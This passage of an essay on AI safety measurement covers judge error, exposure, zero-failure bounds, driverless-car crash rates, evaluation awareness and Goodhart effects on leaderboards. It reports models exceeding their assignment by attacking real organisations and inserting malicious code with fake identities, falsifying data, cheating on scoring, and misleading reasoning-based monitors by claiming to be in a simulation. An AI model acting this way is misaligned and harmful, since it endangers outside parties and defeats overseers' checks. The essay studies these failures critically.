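This requires the judge's error rates to stay the same, but they may change if a new model phrases its replies differently. If the true rate stayed at 5% and B's false positive rate fell from 0.30 to 0.16, the ASR would drop by 13 points with no gain in safety. Developers could check for such changes by having people label a few hundred replies from each new version. The test can also become uninformative if its requests end up in the new model's training data.

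### What Chouldechova and colleagues recommend

Chouldechova and colleagues want testers to define success, the goals that matter and the attacker's capabilities before running any attacks. Testers should then choose comparable estimands whose difference would support the intended claim. They should also check that complying with each request would count as a success under their own definition. These steps take little effort, and they would have prevented both the 392-to-1 comparison and most of the trouble with the political requests.

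The remaining recommendation is to report the judge's error rates separately for each system and attack, and to correct the ASRs where those rates differ. This takes more work, because people have to label replies that the judge passed as well as those it flagged. Testers also need to keep the result of every attempt, because nobody can recover a single-try rate from a published best-of-392 figure.

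## Safety rates, exposure and test conditions

Even a perfectly measured attack success rate isn't a forecast of harm. The amount of harm also depends on exposure, the amount of use over which failures can occur, and on how serious each failure is:

expected harm = uses × share of uses that are dangerous × failure rate × average severity

Suppose one request in 10,000 is dangerous. Model A gets a million requests a month and fails on 1% of the dangerous ones, so it fails about once a month. Model B fails on 0.1% of dangerous requests but gets a billion requests a month, so it fails about 100 times a month. B is the safer choice for a customer, but a regulator with time to investigate only one model should probably start with B.

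### Known risks and pass-or-fail scores

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 79% rely mainly or entirely on the share of tests a model passes. Only 36 distinguish between more and less serious harm. Of those, 14 base their severity ratings on earlier research, industry standards or usage policies. The rest rely on the judgement of the benchmark's builders or a language model, or give no reason.

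The review classed 170 of its 210 benchmarks (81%) as testing only known risks with triggers fixed in advance. Another 33 are designed to find new forms of expected risks, and just two are designed to find unforeseen risks. A model could pass all 170 benchmarks and still have a serious fault that none of them covers. The review also found that 68% of the 210 test single exchanges, so they miss harm that builds up over a conversation.

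### How often people make each request

Yu and colleagues propose combining the refusal rate with prevalence, the share of real requests that fall into a category:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

They apply this formula to Claude 3 Haiku, an old Anthropic model. The refusal rates come from the AIR 2024 benchmark and the prevalences from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The table converts their figures into counts per million requests.

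| Category | Refusal rate | Requests per million | Not refused, recalculated | Not refused, as published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 500 | 11 | 10 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 1,400 | 69 | 70 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 7,900 | 1,533 | 11,500 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 59,300 | 9,014 | 1,200 |

The published results for violence and sexual content don't follow from the formula unless the two prevalences are swapped. Sexual requests are probably more common on a public chatbot than requests about violence and extremism, so the mistake is more likely to be in the results than in the prevalences. If so, the most frequent failure is sexual content, not violence as the paper reports.

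Refusal rates for self-harm and sexual content differ by only 13 percentage points, but the model would fail to refuse about 820 times as many sexual requests as self-harm requests. The self-harm failures would still do more total damage if each were more than about 820 times as bad as a sexual-content failure.

The formula assumes that the model refuses real requests as often as it refuses the benchmark's requests in the same category. If real requests are milder or more ambiguous, the model would probably refuse fewer of them. The formula also counts every answer as a failure, even a harmless one. The results are better for deciding which categories to investigate than for predicting how many people will come to harm.

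Yu and colleagues also account for severity in a trial benchmark on US teenagers' mental health. After consulting experts, they weight four levels of need from a clinical scale at 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. They estimate that ChatGPT responds inadequately in 4.2% of US teenagers' conversations about non-suicidal self-injury, or around 100,000 a month. The monthly count depends on how often they assume teenagers have such conversations. "Inadequate" means that the chatbot did too little to build a trusting relationship, not that it caused harm.

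### When no test fails

A model that never fails a test may still fail in use. If its true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, it has a probability of (1 − p)^n of passing all n tests. The highest rate compatible with a perfect result, at 95% confidence, is the one at which this probability is 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a model completes 1,000 tests with no failures, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%. If it then handles a million sessions like the tests, it could fail in up to 3,000 of them. To show that the rate is below one in a million, a developer needs about three million tests without a failure.

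Repeating the same tests lowers the limit less than the formula implies. If the 1,000 tests are ten runs of 100 prompts, and the prompt completely determines whether the model fails, only 100 of the tests are independent and the limit is 3%.

The limit also applies only to the situation tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test by Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in AI models. When the prompt for a simulated research task explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, Astra falsified no data in 20,000 runs, which puts the upper limit at 0.015%. Without the explanation, it falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), about 11 times that limit.

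### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are a good example of a safety rate with a known exposure, because their operators record every mile. An older measure, miles per disengagement, divides the miles driven by the number of times a test driver takes over from the software. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, improved from about 30,000 miles per disengagement to about 60,000 in four years. Some of this improvement could be due to when drivers chose to take over. A nervous driver who takes over near every cyclist makes the software look worse, and a company can improve its figure by telling drivers to wait longer before they intervene.

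Crashes per million miles don't depend on a test driver's caution. Waymo's researchers compare the crash rate of its driverless cars with a benchmark for human drivers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises their studies. Over the first 7.1 million miles, Waymo's rate was 55% lower for police-reported crashes and 80% lower for crashes with any reported injury. A peer-reviewed study in *Traffic Injury Prevention* (2025) extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and 11 types of crash. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

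Insurance claims provide a partial check. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers. Compared with people driving the newest cars, which have driver-assistance features, it had 86% and 90% fewer. Both sources separate injuries from other damage, so readers can see that Waymo's advantage isn't confined to minor collisions.

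The main weakness in comparing Waymo with human drivers is the human benchmark, because people don't report every crash to the police and researchers have to estimate how many are missing. If Waymo has 1.0 crashes per million miles and human drivers have 2.0 on record, Waymo's rate is 50% lower. But if a third of human crashes went unreported, the human rate is really 3.0 and Waymo's is 67% lower. The 7.1-million-mile study corrected for underreporting, vehicle type and road type, but a different correction would have given a different percentage.

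The average human driver may be too easy a standard, since the average includes drunk and sleeping drivers. The results apply only to the cities and conditions in which Waymo operates. The crash and insurance studies share some authors, so neither is a fully independent check on the other.

Deaths are harder to compare because they are rare. A fleet with no deaths in 7.14 million miles has a 95% upper limit of about 42 deaths per 100 million miles (3 ÷ 7.14 million), far above the US average of a little over one. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* gives the limit as 0.42, well below the average, but that is the rate per million miles. A fleet would need about 250 million miles without a death to show that its death rate is lower than average. Waymo passed 200 million miles in February 2026, so a useful comparison is only now becoming possible.

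Waymo's record doesn't apply to other driving software. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source system, in simulation and on a test track. The system crashed about three times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the average for human drivers. The test also revealed previously unknown unsafe situations without putting the public at risk.

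### Replaying real work

AI developers rarely publish a safety rate comparable to crashes per million miles, but one test in OpenAI's card comes fairly close. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, each redid the final turn of these tasks with simulated tools, and an automated monitor graded any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking.

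| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks flagged at level 1 or 2 | 13.62% | 19.46% |
| Flags at level 3 or above | 34 (0.063%) | 73 (0.135%) |

These figures include severity and come from real requests, so they are more informative than a pass rate on invented ones. At Astra's rate, a million similar tasks would produce about 630 severe flags. OpenAI warns that the results don't directly measure safety for outside customers, whose work differs from its employees'. The flags are also an AI monitor's judgements, not confirmed cases of harm.

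OpenAI now monitors all of Astra's tool use for outside customers, so it could publish the rate of severe incidents per million real tasks. A human benchmark would be harder to find. Employees with the same access might also delete the wrong files, but few companies keep comparable records of how often they do.

### Tests that models recognise

A driverless car has no reason to drive differently because researchers are counting its crashes. A language model may behave differently if it recognises a test, an ability that researchers call evaluation awareness. The measured failure rate is then a mixture:

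measured rate = a × r + (1 − a) × u

A model's measured failure rate is ar + (1 − a)u, where a is the share of tests it recognises as tests, r is its failure rate on those, and u is its failure rate on the rest. Suppose the measured rate is 1% and the model never fails a test it recognises. Then u is 2% if the model recognises half the tests, and 20% if it recognises 95% of them.

The effect of test recognition on safety rates depends heavily on how common it is, which is hard to measure. In 50.6% of Apollo's samples at the highest reasoning setting, Astra stated in its reasoning that it was being tested. If it recognised half the runs of the research task as tests and always behaved well in those, the overall 0.17% rate of falsified data would mean a rate of 0.34% in the other runs. That is still low, but a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. Apollo had only three days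 for its tests, and it concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

One way to check whether a model recognizes a test without saying so is to examine its internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the activity of six models and found that the classifiers could distinguish test prompts from prompts typical of real use. Given one prompt of each kind, the best classifier for each model would pick out the test prompt more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' activity therefore contains information about whether a prompt is a test, but this result does not show that the models use it.

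Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews several studies. In one, researchers trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity during a test until it behaved as it did with real users. Another found that mentioning being tested has little effect on what reasoning models do. The paper also reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

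When OpenAI replayed tasks, Astra's reasoning mentioned a possible test in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original work. After OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model's reasoning mentioned a possible test, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol. The excluded tasks therefore can't explain this improvement, but Astra might have recognized other tests without mentioning it.

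### Two tests with opposite rankings

OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, both tested whether Astra would attack targets outside its assignment while working on very hard cybersecurity problems. OpenAI hid a second copy of the answer in the infrastructure around the test. AISI ran a simulation in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident, and checked whether the model would carry out a supply-chain attack by putting malicious code into software that other people use.

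| Runs with an attack outside the assignment | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's test | 0% | 55.4% |
| AISI's test | 29.2% | 6.3% |

A reader who saw only the first row would conclude that Astra respects boundaries far better than Sol, but the second row supports the opposite conclusion. Neither test can therefore be treated as a measure of a model's general tendency to stay within its assignment. OpenAI cautions that its 0% result covers two planted services and is only limited evidence about other tasks.

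According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), AISI ran its test with no live systems within reach and with the cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block such activity, turned off. The older models never asked for permission, but Astra often did and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval.

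Changing the instructions made a larger difference than changing the model. In an earlier AISI result in OpenAI's card, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention whether the internet was in scope, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they excluded it more explicitly. That is a 30-fold difference, while Astra's rate in the later test was less than five times Sol's. Astra's rates of 12% in the earlier test and 29.2% in the later one differ by too much to be chance, so the tests probably used different versions of the scenario or different definitions of an attack.

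These rates could also be too high because models recognize the test. A model may attack because it has correctly concluded that nothing in the simulation is real. AISI regards this as the main limitation of its result. The rate also lacks a measure of exposure, since nobody knows how often users give an agent internet access, no filters and a nearly impossible hacking task.

### Incidents on the real internet

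Before AISI published its simulation, models had attacked real targets during tests. Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. It later found a fourth incident. In all four, the models were told there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left it on.

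AISI disclosed a separate case shortly afterwards. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise in which AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the filters. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and used fake identities to press for its approval. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

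These cases give very different rates depending on the denominator.

| Evidence | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first search, of cyber tests with possible internet access | 6 of about 141,000 | 1 in 23,500 |
| Anthropic's later search, of many kinds of transcript | 7 of about 481 million | 1 in 69 million |
| AISI's runs with Claude Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 1 in 5 |

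The second rate is so low mainly because most of those transcripts involved no opportunity to attack anyone. The third is the closest to a failure rate given the opportunity, but it comes from one exercise. The runs in that exercise weren't independent, because one agent left public instructions and accounts that later agents found and used. AISI says it can't yet estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

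The programmer Simon Willison found the attacks unsurprising, given that AISI had provided internet access and disabled the filters. Those conditions are a good reason not to apply the rate to ordinary users. But AISI had considered such conditions an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not expect behaviour this severe.

### What the system cards had measured

Anthropic's system cards had reported milder versions of the same faults. Claude Fable 5 had rationalised price-fixing in a business simulation, and Claude Mythos Preview had taken reckless steps to find user credentials. But in its later assessment of the incidents, Anthropic writes that its pre-release audits "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

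The problem was Anthropic's choice of tests, which had never included a cybersecurity exercise that both had no solution within its scope and gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real. Adding tests based on these incidents does not remove the danger of testing only known risks, because the next fault may arise somewhere else.

Anthropic also changed its explanation of why the models had attacked real systems. It first thought they believed they were in a simulation, as they repeatedly wrote in their reasoning. Its researchers then reran Mythos 5 from points in its transcript with clearer evidence that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but generally continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. A model's statements about being in a test are therefore a poor guide to what it would do if it knew it wasn't in one.

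In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took such actions about 30% of the time, and only after stating that the environment was simulated. The drop is encouraging, but Anthropic is cautious about applying either figure to the real world.

Unrealistic conditions can distort capability results in the same way. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took control of a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run. The network had no human defenders, one security feature was off, and a configuration error gave the model an easier starting point than AISI had intended. A skilled person guiding the model might have improved its results, though. The 100% success rate doesn't show that the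 model could break into any well-defended company, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against that conclusion.

### The developers' case

Developers can fairly reply that a system card reports more than its lowest failure rate. OpenAI's card combines dozens of tests with written judgements and includes the unfavourable findings from AISI and Apollo. OpenAI also warns repeatedly in the card that its error rates don't represent ordinary use, because many of the tests consist of cases that earlier models had handled badly, though such cases are still useful for comparing models.

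But the card's summary also states that Astra is better than Sol at "staying within its authorized scope", and readers are more likely to remember that than the qualifications. The claim is true of OpenAI's tests but not of AISI's. The summary would have been more accurate if it had named the situations where Astra did better.

A safety case could make such claims easier to check. AISI defines it as a structured argument that a system is safe within a particular training or deployment context. As with Kane's approach to validation, the developer has to state each step from the evidence to the conclusion, including how use will differ from the tests. A critic can then dispute a step, such as an assumption about how often dangerous situations arise.

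Models in public use have safeguards that testers often remove. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour in its incidents, and that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked the three incidents it studied closely. If a model attempts something severe once in 1,600 tasks and a monitor misses one attempt in ten, a severe action gets through once in 16,000 tasks.

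That calculation assumes that the monitor is equally likely to miss every attempt. Anthropic also tested monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards, and they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model claimed in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, and the monitors accepted this claim, so the reasoning that accompanied the attack also prevented its detection.

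## What happens when a metric becomes a target

People may behave differently when a number affects their pay, just as a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Suppose the call centre manager starts paying a bonus for every call. Worker B, who took fewer calls than worker A but solved more problems, can earn more by working like A. If she does, her calls per hour rise by half, but she solves 6.0 problems an hour instead of 7.2.

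Calls per hour never measured whether workers solved callers' problems, but that did no harm when the manager used it only to decide how many phone lines to rent. The bonus gives every worker a reason to put less effort into solving problems. The gap between calls per hour and how well workers do the whole job therefore grows, and a bigger bonus makes it grow faster.

### Goodhart's and Campbell's observations

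In the early 1970s, central banks began setting targets for the money supply to control inflation. Money can be counted in several ways, and each country tended to target the measure whose relationship with national income had been most stable. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. At a conference in Sydney that year, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes".

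*Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account evidently by Goodhart himself, calls the original remark a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited evidence. In 1997 the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave it its better-known wording, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. According to the 2018 account, the breakdowns seemed worst for the versions of money that central banks had chosen as targets. One explanation is that people change their behaviour to meet a target. Another is that the authorities want to report success, so they may ignore manipulation by those they regulate.

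Donald Campbell, who had devised the multitrait-multimethod comparison with Fiske, proposed two "pessimistic laws" in the mid-1970s: the more people use a number for social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

The sociologist Jerome Skolnick found that when American police departments were under pressure to raise the share of crimes they solved, a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries. He probably hadn't committed some of them. This distorted both the police statistics and the sentences.

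Campbell's other examples include a school programme in Texarkana that paid contractors according to how much pupils' test scores improved. The contractors taught the answers to questions on the final test, and defended this by arguing that a higher score on that test was the agreed goal. Campbell thought achievement tests could be good indicators under normal teaching but lost this value when the score became the goal.

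*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways in which relying harder on a metric can become useless or harmful. Some of them don't require anyone to cheat or even change their behaviour.

### Picking the highest score

Choosing whoever has the highest score is enough to make a number misleading. Suppose that:

score = true value + error

If the error is independent of the true value, and both follow a normal distribution, then the share of a high scorer's lead that comes from error is, on average:

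variance of the error ÷ (variance of the true value + variance of the error)

When models' true values and measurement errors have equal variance, half of the top scorer's lead over the average is expected to be error. If models average 60 on a test and the best one scores 80, its true value is probably about 70, and it would score about 70 on a new test of the same kind. The errors cancel out in the average of all the models, so the same scores can describe the whole group reliably while overstating the best model's true value.

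Chance may explain part of what Goodhart saw. When a central bank picks the measure of money with the best record, that record is partly luck, so the relationship would probably have weakened even if nobody had reacted to the target.

A developer can produce the same effect with its own models. If it tests several equally good variants and publishes only the best score, the top variant's lead is entirely measurement error. The table gives the expected inflation for normally distributed errors.

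| Variants tested | Inflation of the best score, in standard deviations of the error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 27 | 2.0 |
| 50 | 2.25 |

The first few variants matter most, since going from 10 to 50 adds less than going from 1 to 3.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which users type a request, see replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical method turns the votes into a score for each model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers could test many private variants there and publish only the score of the one they released. Meta tested 27 in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and another 16 on the Arena's leaderboard for models that interpret images. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models are also on the leaderboard.

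To measure the effect of luck, the researchers entered two identical copies of one Cohere model without telling the Arena. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the confidence intervals overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer who publishes only the higher score exploits that noise.

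The size of the advantage is a better reason for doubt. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but their paper reports a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. LMArena replies that the simulation's result depends on an arbitrary choice of how much the variants differ. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes. On the Elo scale, an 11-point lead means winning about 51.6% of votes instead of 50%.

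The table above suggests the gain could be somewhat larger with fewer votes. The margins of error on the two identical copies were about 21 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 11. With errors that large, the best of 27 equally good variants would score about 21 points too high. LMArena's figure of 11 points implies a standard deviation of about 5 (11 ÷ 2.25), which is plausible if its variants had more votes. Even a small gain can matter on a crowded leaderboard, since only 17 points separated the two copies.

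LMArena also argues that the bias disappears as users cast new votes on the released model. It eventually does, but if a variant was chosen after 3,000 votes and those votes still count, 60% of the inflation remains after another 2,000 (3,000 ÷ 5,000). LMArena planned to label scores "provisional" until a model had 2,000 fresh votes, but only if its developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel. Counting only votes cast after the developer chose a variant would remove this bias completely.

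Willison was disappointed by LMArena's first response, which emphasised that it publishes only the score of the model a developer releases. In his view, this skips over the problem that developers can choose the highest-scoring variant and keep the other scores secret. LMArena's best defence is that a developer's variants usually do differ, and that helping developers find their best model is useful. If so, choosing the highest scorer produces a real gain as well as an inflated score, though the gain is in whatever Arena users vote for.

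The two sides also disagree about access. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic laboratories and concluded that only some developers knew about the option. LMArena says its policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as capacity allowed.

Developers can also train on the requests they collect from the Arena. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from 0% to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model improved little on other tasks. This resembles Gulliksen's case of pupils whose coaching raises their test scores but doesn't improve their schoolwork. LMArena fairly objects that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI judge, so the result doesn't show how much the model would gain on the Arena itself.

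### Effort on measured and unmeasured tasks

The call bonus changes the work itself, whereas selection only inflates the score. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the standard economic account of how incentives change work. In its model, an employee divides effort between several tasks, and the employer can measure some of them better than others.

Suppose there are two tasks and the employer can measure only one. A bonus makes effort on the measured task more rewarding. If both tasks draw on the same time and energy, the employee will put less into the other. In a simple version of the model that ignores the risk of uncertain pay, the best bonus for each unit of measured effort is:

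b = v₁ − d · v₂

Here v₁ is the value to the employer of an extra unit of effort on the measured task, and v₂ is the value of an extra unit on the unmeasured task. The displacement rate, d, is how many units of unmeasured effort the employee gives up for each extra unit of measured effort.

For example, suppose an extra hour spent getting through calls is worth $30 to the call centre, and an extra hour spent solving problems properly is worth $40. If each extra hour on calls takes a quarter of an hour away from solving problems, the best bonus for calls is $20. If it takes away three-quarters of an hour, the best bonus is zero. Beyond that point, any bonus for calls does more harm than good, even though handling calls is useful. Better measurement wouldn't help, because the phone log already counts calls perfectly and the harm comes from the time taken away from solving problems.

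The model therefore explains why many employers pay a fixed salary even when they have good measures of output. In a talk reported by MIT Sloan, Holmstrom used the example of teachers, who may neglect to teach skills such as creativity if their pay depends mainly on test scores. A fixed salary works only if employees will make a reasonable effort without a bonus, out of professional pride or concern for their reputation. If they won't, a bonus may be better than none even if it distorts how they divide their effort.

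An employer can also split the tasks into separate jobs. The Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings' *Bengt Holmström and the Black Box of the Firm* gives the example of a teacher who teaches only mathematics and earns a bonus for mathematics scores. This removes the conflict between subjects, but the teacher can still neglect any mathematics that the test doesn't cover.

### Pull-request targets, token use and agents

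The company that He and colleagues studied had a target for merged pull requests but mostly did not measure careful review, so the target may have diverted effort from reviewing. Merged requests per engineer more than doubled, while the share of requests with a written comment from a human reviewer fell by nearly half.

The model predicts this pattern, but AI tools could have caused it without any target, and the timing of the gains suggests that the tools were the cause. Handing much of the reviewing to AI may also have been a sensible use of people's time. A similar company with the same tools and no target would be a useful comparison.

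Rewarding people for how many AI tokens they use is harder to defend than rewarding merged requests, because tokens are an input that the company pays for, while a merged request is at least an output. In a calculation of total factor productivity, tokens belong in the denominator, so an employee who runs an agent on pointless tasks to meet a token target lowers the company's productivity. "Tokenmaxxing", slang for using as many tokens as possible, comes up in *Programmer "Productivity"*, a collection of comments by the economist DeLong. One of them, from the *Financial Times*, mentions that Uber used up its AI budget for 2026 in one quarter. This shows how quickly the cost of unrestricted use can grow, though not that Uber rewarded token use or that the tokens were wasted.

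AI systems can also pursue a score at the expense of the task, as some did by cheating in METR's time-horizon tests. During a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. METR reported in August 2026 that they seemed to have done so mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

### Remedies and their costs

Keeping test questions secret makes it harder to train on them, but it doesn't stop developers from choosing which scores to publish. Arena users write new requests every day, and a developer can still publish only the best of 27 scores. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to find faulty questions, and recent audits of coding and mathematics benchmarks found many.

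It also requires trust in whoever holds the questions. Branford and Kraft recount that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and agreed with Epoch AI to keep their partnership secret until OpenAI announced its o3 model. OpenAI promised only verbally not to train on the problems. This doesn't show that OpenAI broke its promise, but readers of the score could not take the arrangement into account.

Replacing the tasks regularly limits how long a leaked answer is useful, but it means continually writing new tasks and makes scores from different editions harder to compare. If a model's true success rate is 50%, its scores on two separate sets of 100 tasks from the same pool could differ by 14 points through chance. Keeping some tasks in every edition helps link the scores, but those tasks are also the most likely to leak.

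Using several measures helps with both selection and diverted effort. If the true value and the error have equal variances, averaging four tests with independent errors reduces the share of a winner's lead that comes from error from one-half to one-fifth. Tests with the same format or AI judge probably share some errors, which makes averaging less effective. A second measure can also protect a task that people would otherwise neglect. For example, when a model is scored on how often it refuses harmful requests, an over-refusal test checks whether it still answers harmless ones. Someone still has to decide how to weight the measures, and people can still neglect whatever none of them covers.

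Soviet nail factories show how hard it can be to find a substitute metric. When planners judged the factories by weight, they made the largest nails, and when planners switched to the number of nails, they made the smallest. Setting targets for both would have ruled out these extremes, but the factories still wouldn't have known from the targets which sizes builders needed.

For Chatbot Arena, Singh and colleagues propose publishing every variant's score permanently and limiting the number of private variants each developer can test at a time, for example to three. By the table above, the best of three equally good variants would still have a score inflated by 0.85 standard deviations, so the limit alone isn't enough. Publishing every score would let readers correct for selection and would place almost no burden on the Arena. However, developers would have to reveal unsuccessful variants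 and might test fewer models as a result.

An outside evaluator discovered the cheating in Texarkana. Outsiders have less reason to make the results look good, but they need time and access, and may depend on the company being evaluated for both. The company may also keep much of the evidence from readers, as Anthropic did with METR's assessment. Evaluators who rely on a developer for funding or future access may hesitate to publish bad news.

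The remaining option is to make less depend on the metric. Campbell noted that people in Chicago trusted the census more than the election results, although elections had far more safeguards against fraud. He thought they were right, because votes had long decided who got jobs, money and power, while hardly anyone had used census figures for political decisions. Similarly, Anthropic says it collects code counts but doesn't use them to set pay. A company that does this gives up a simple way to reward people and has to rely more on managers' judgement, which has its own biases.
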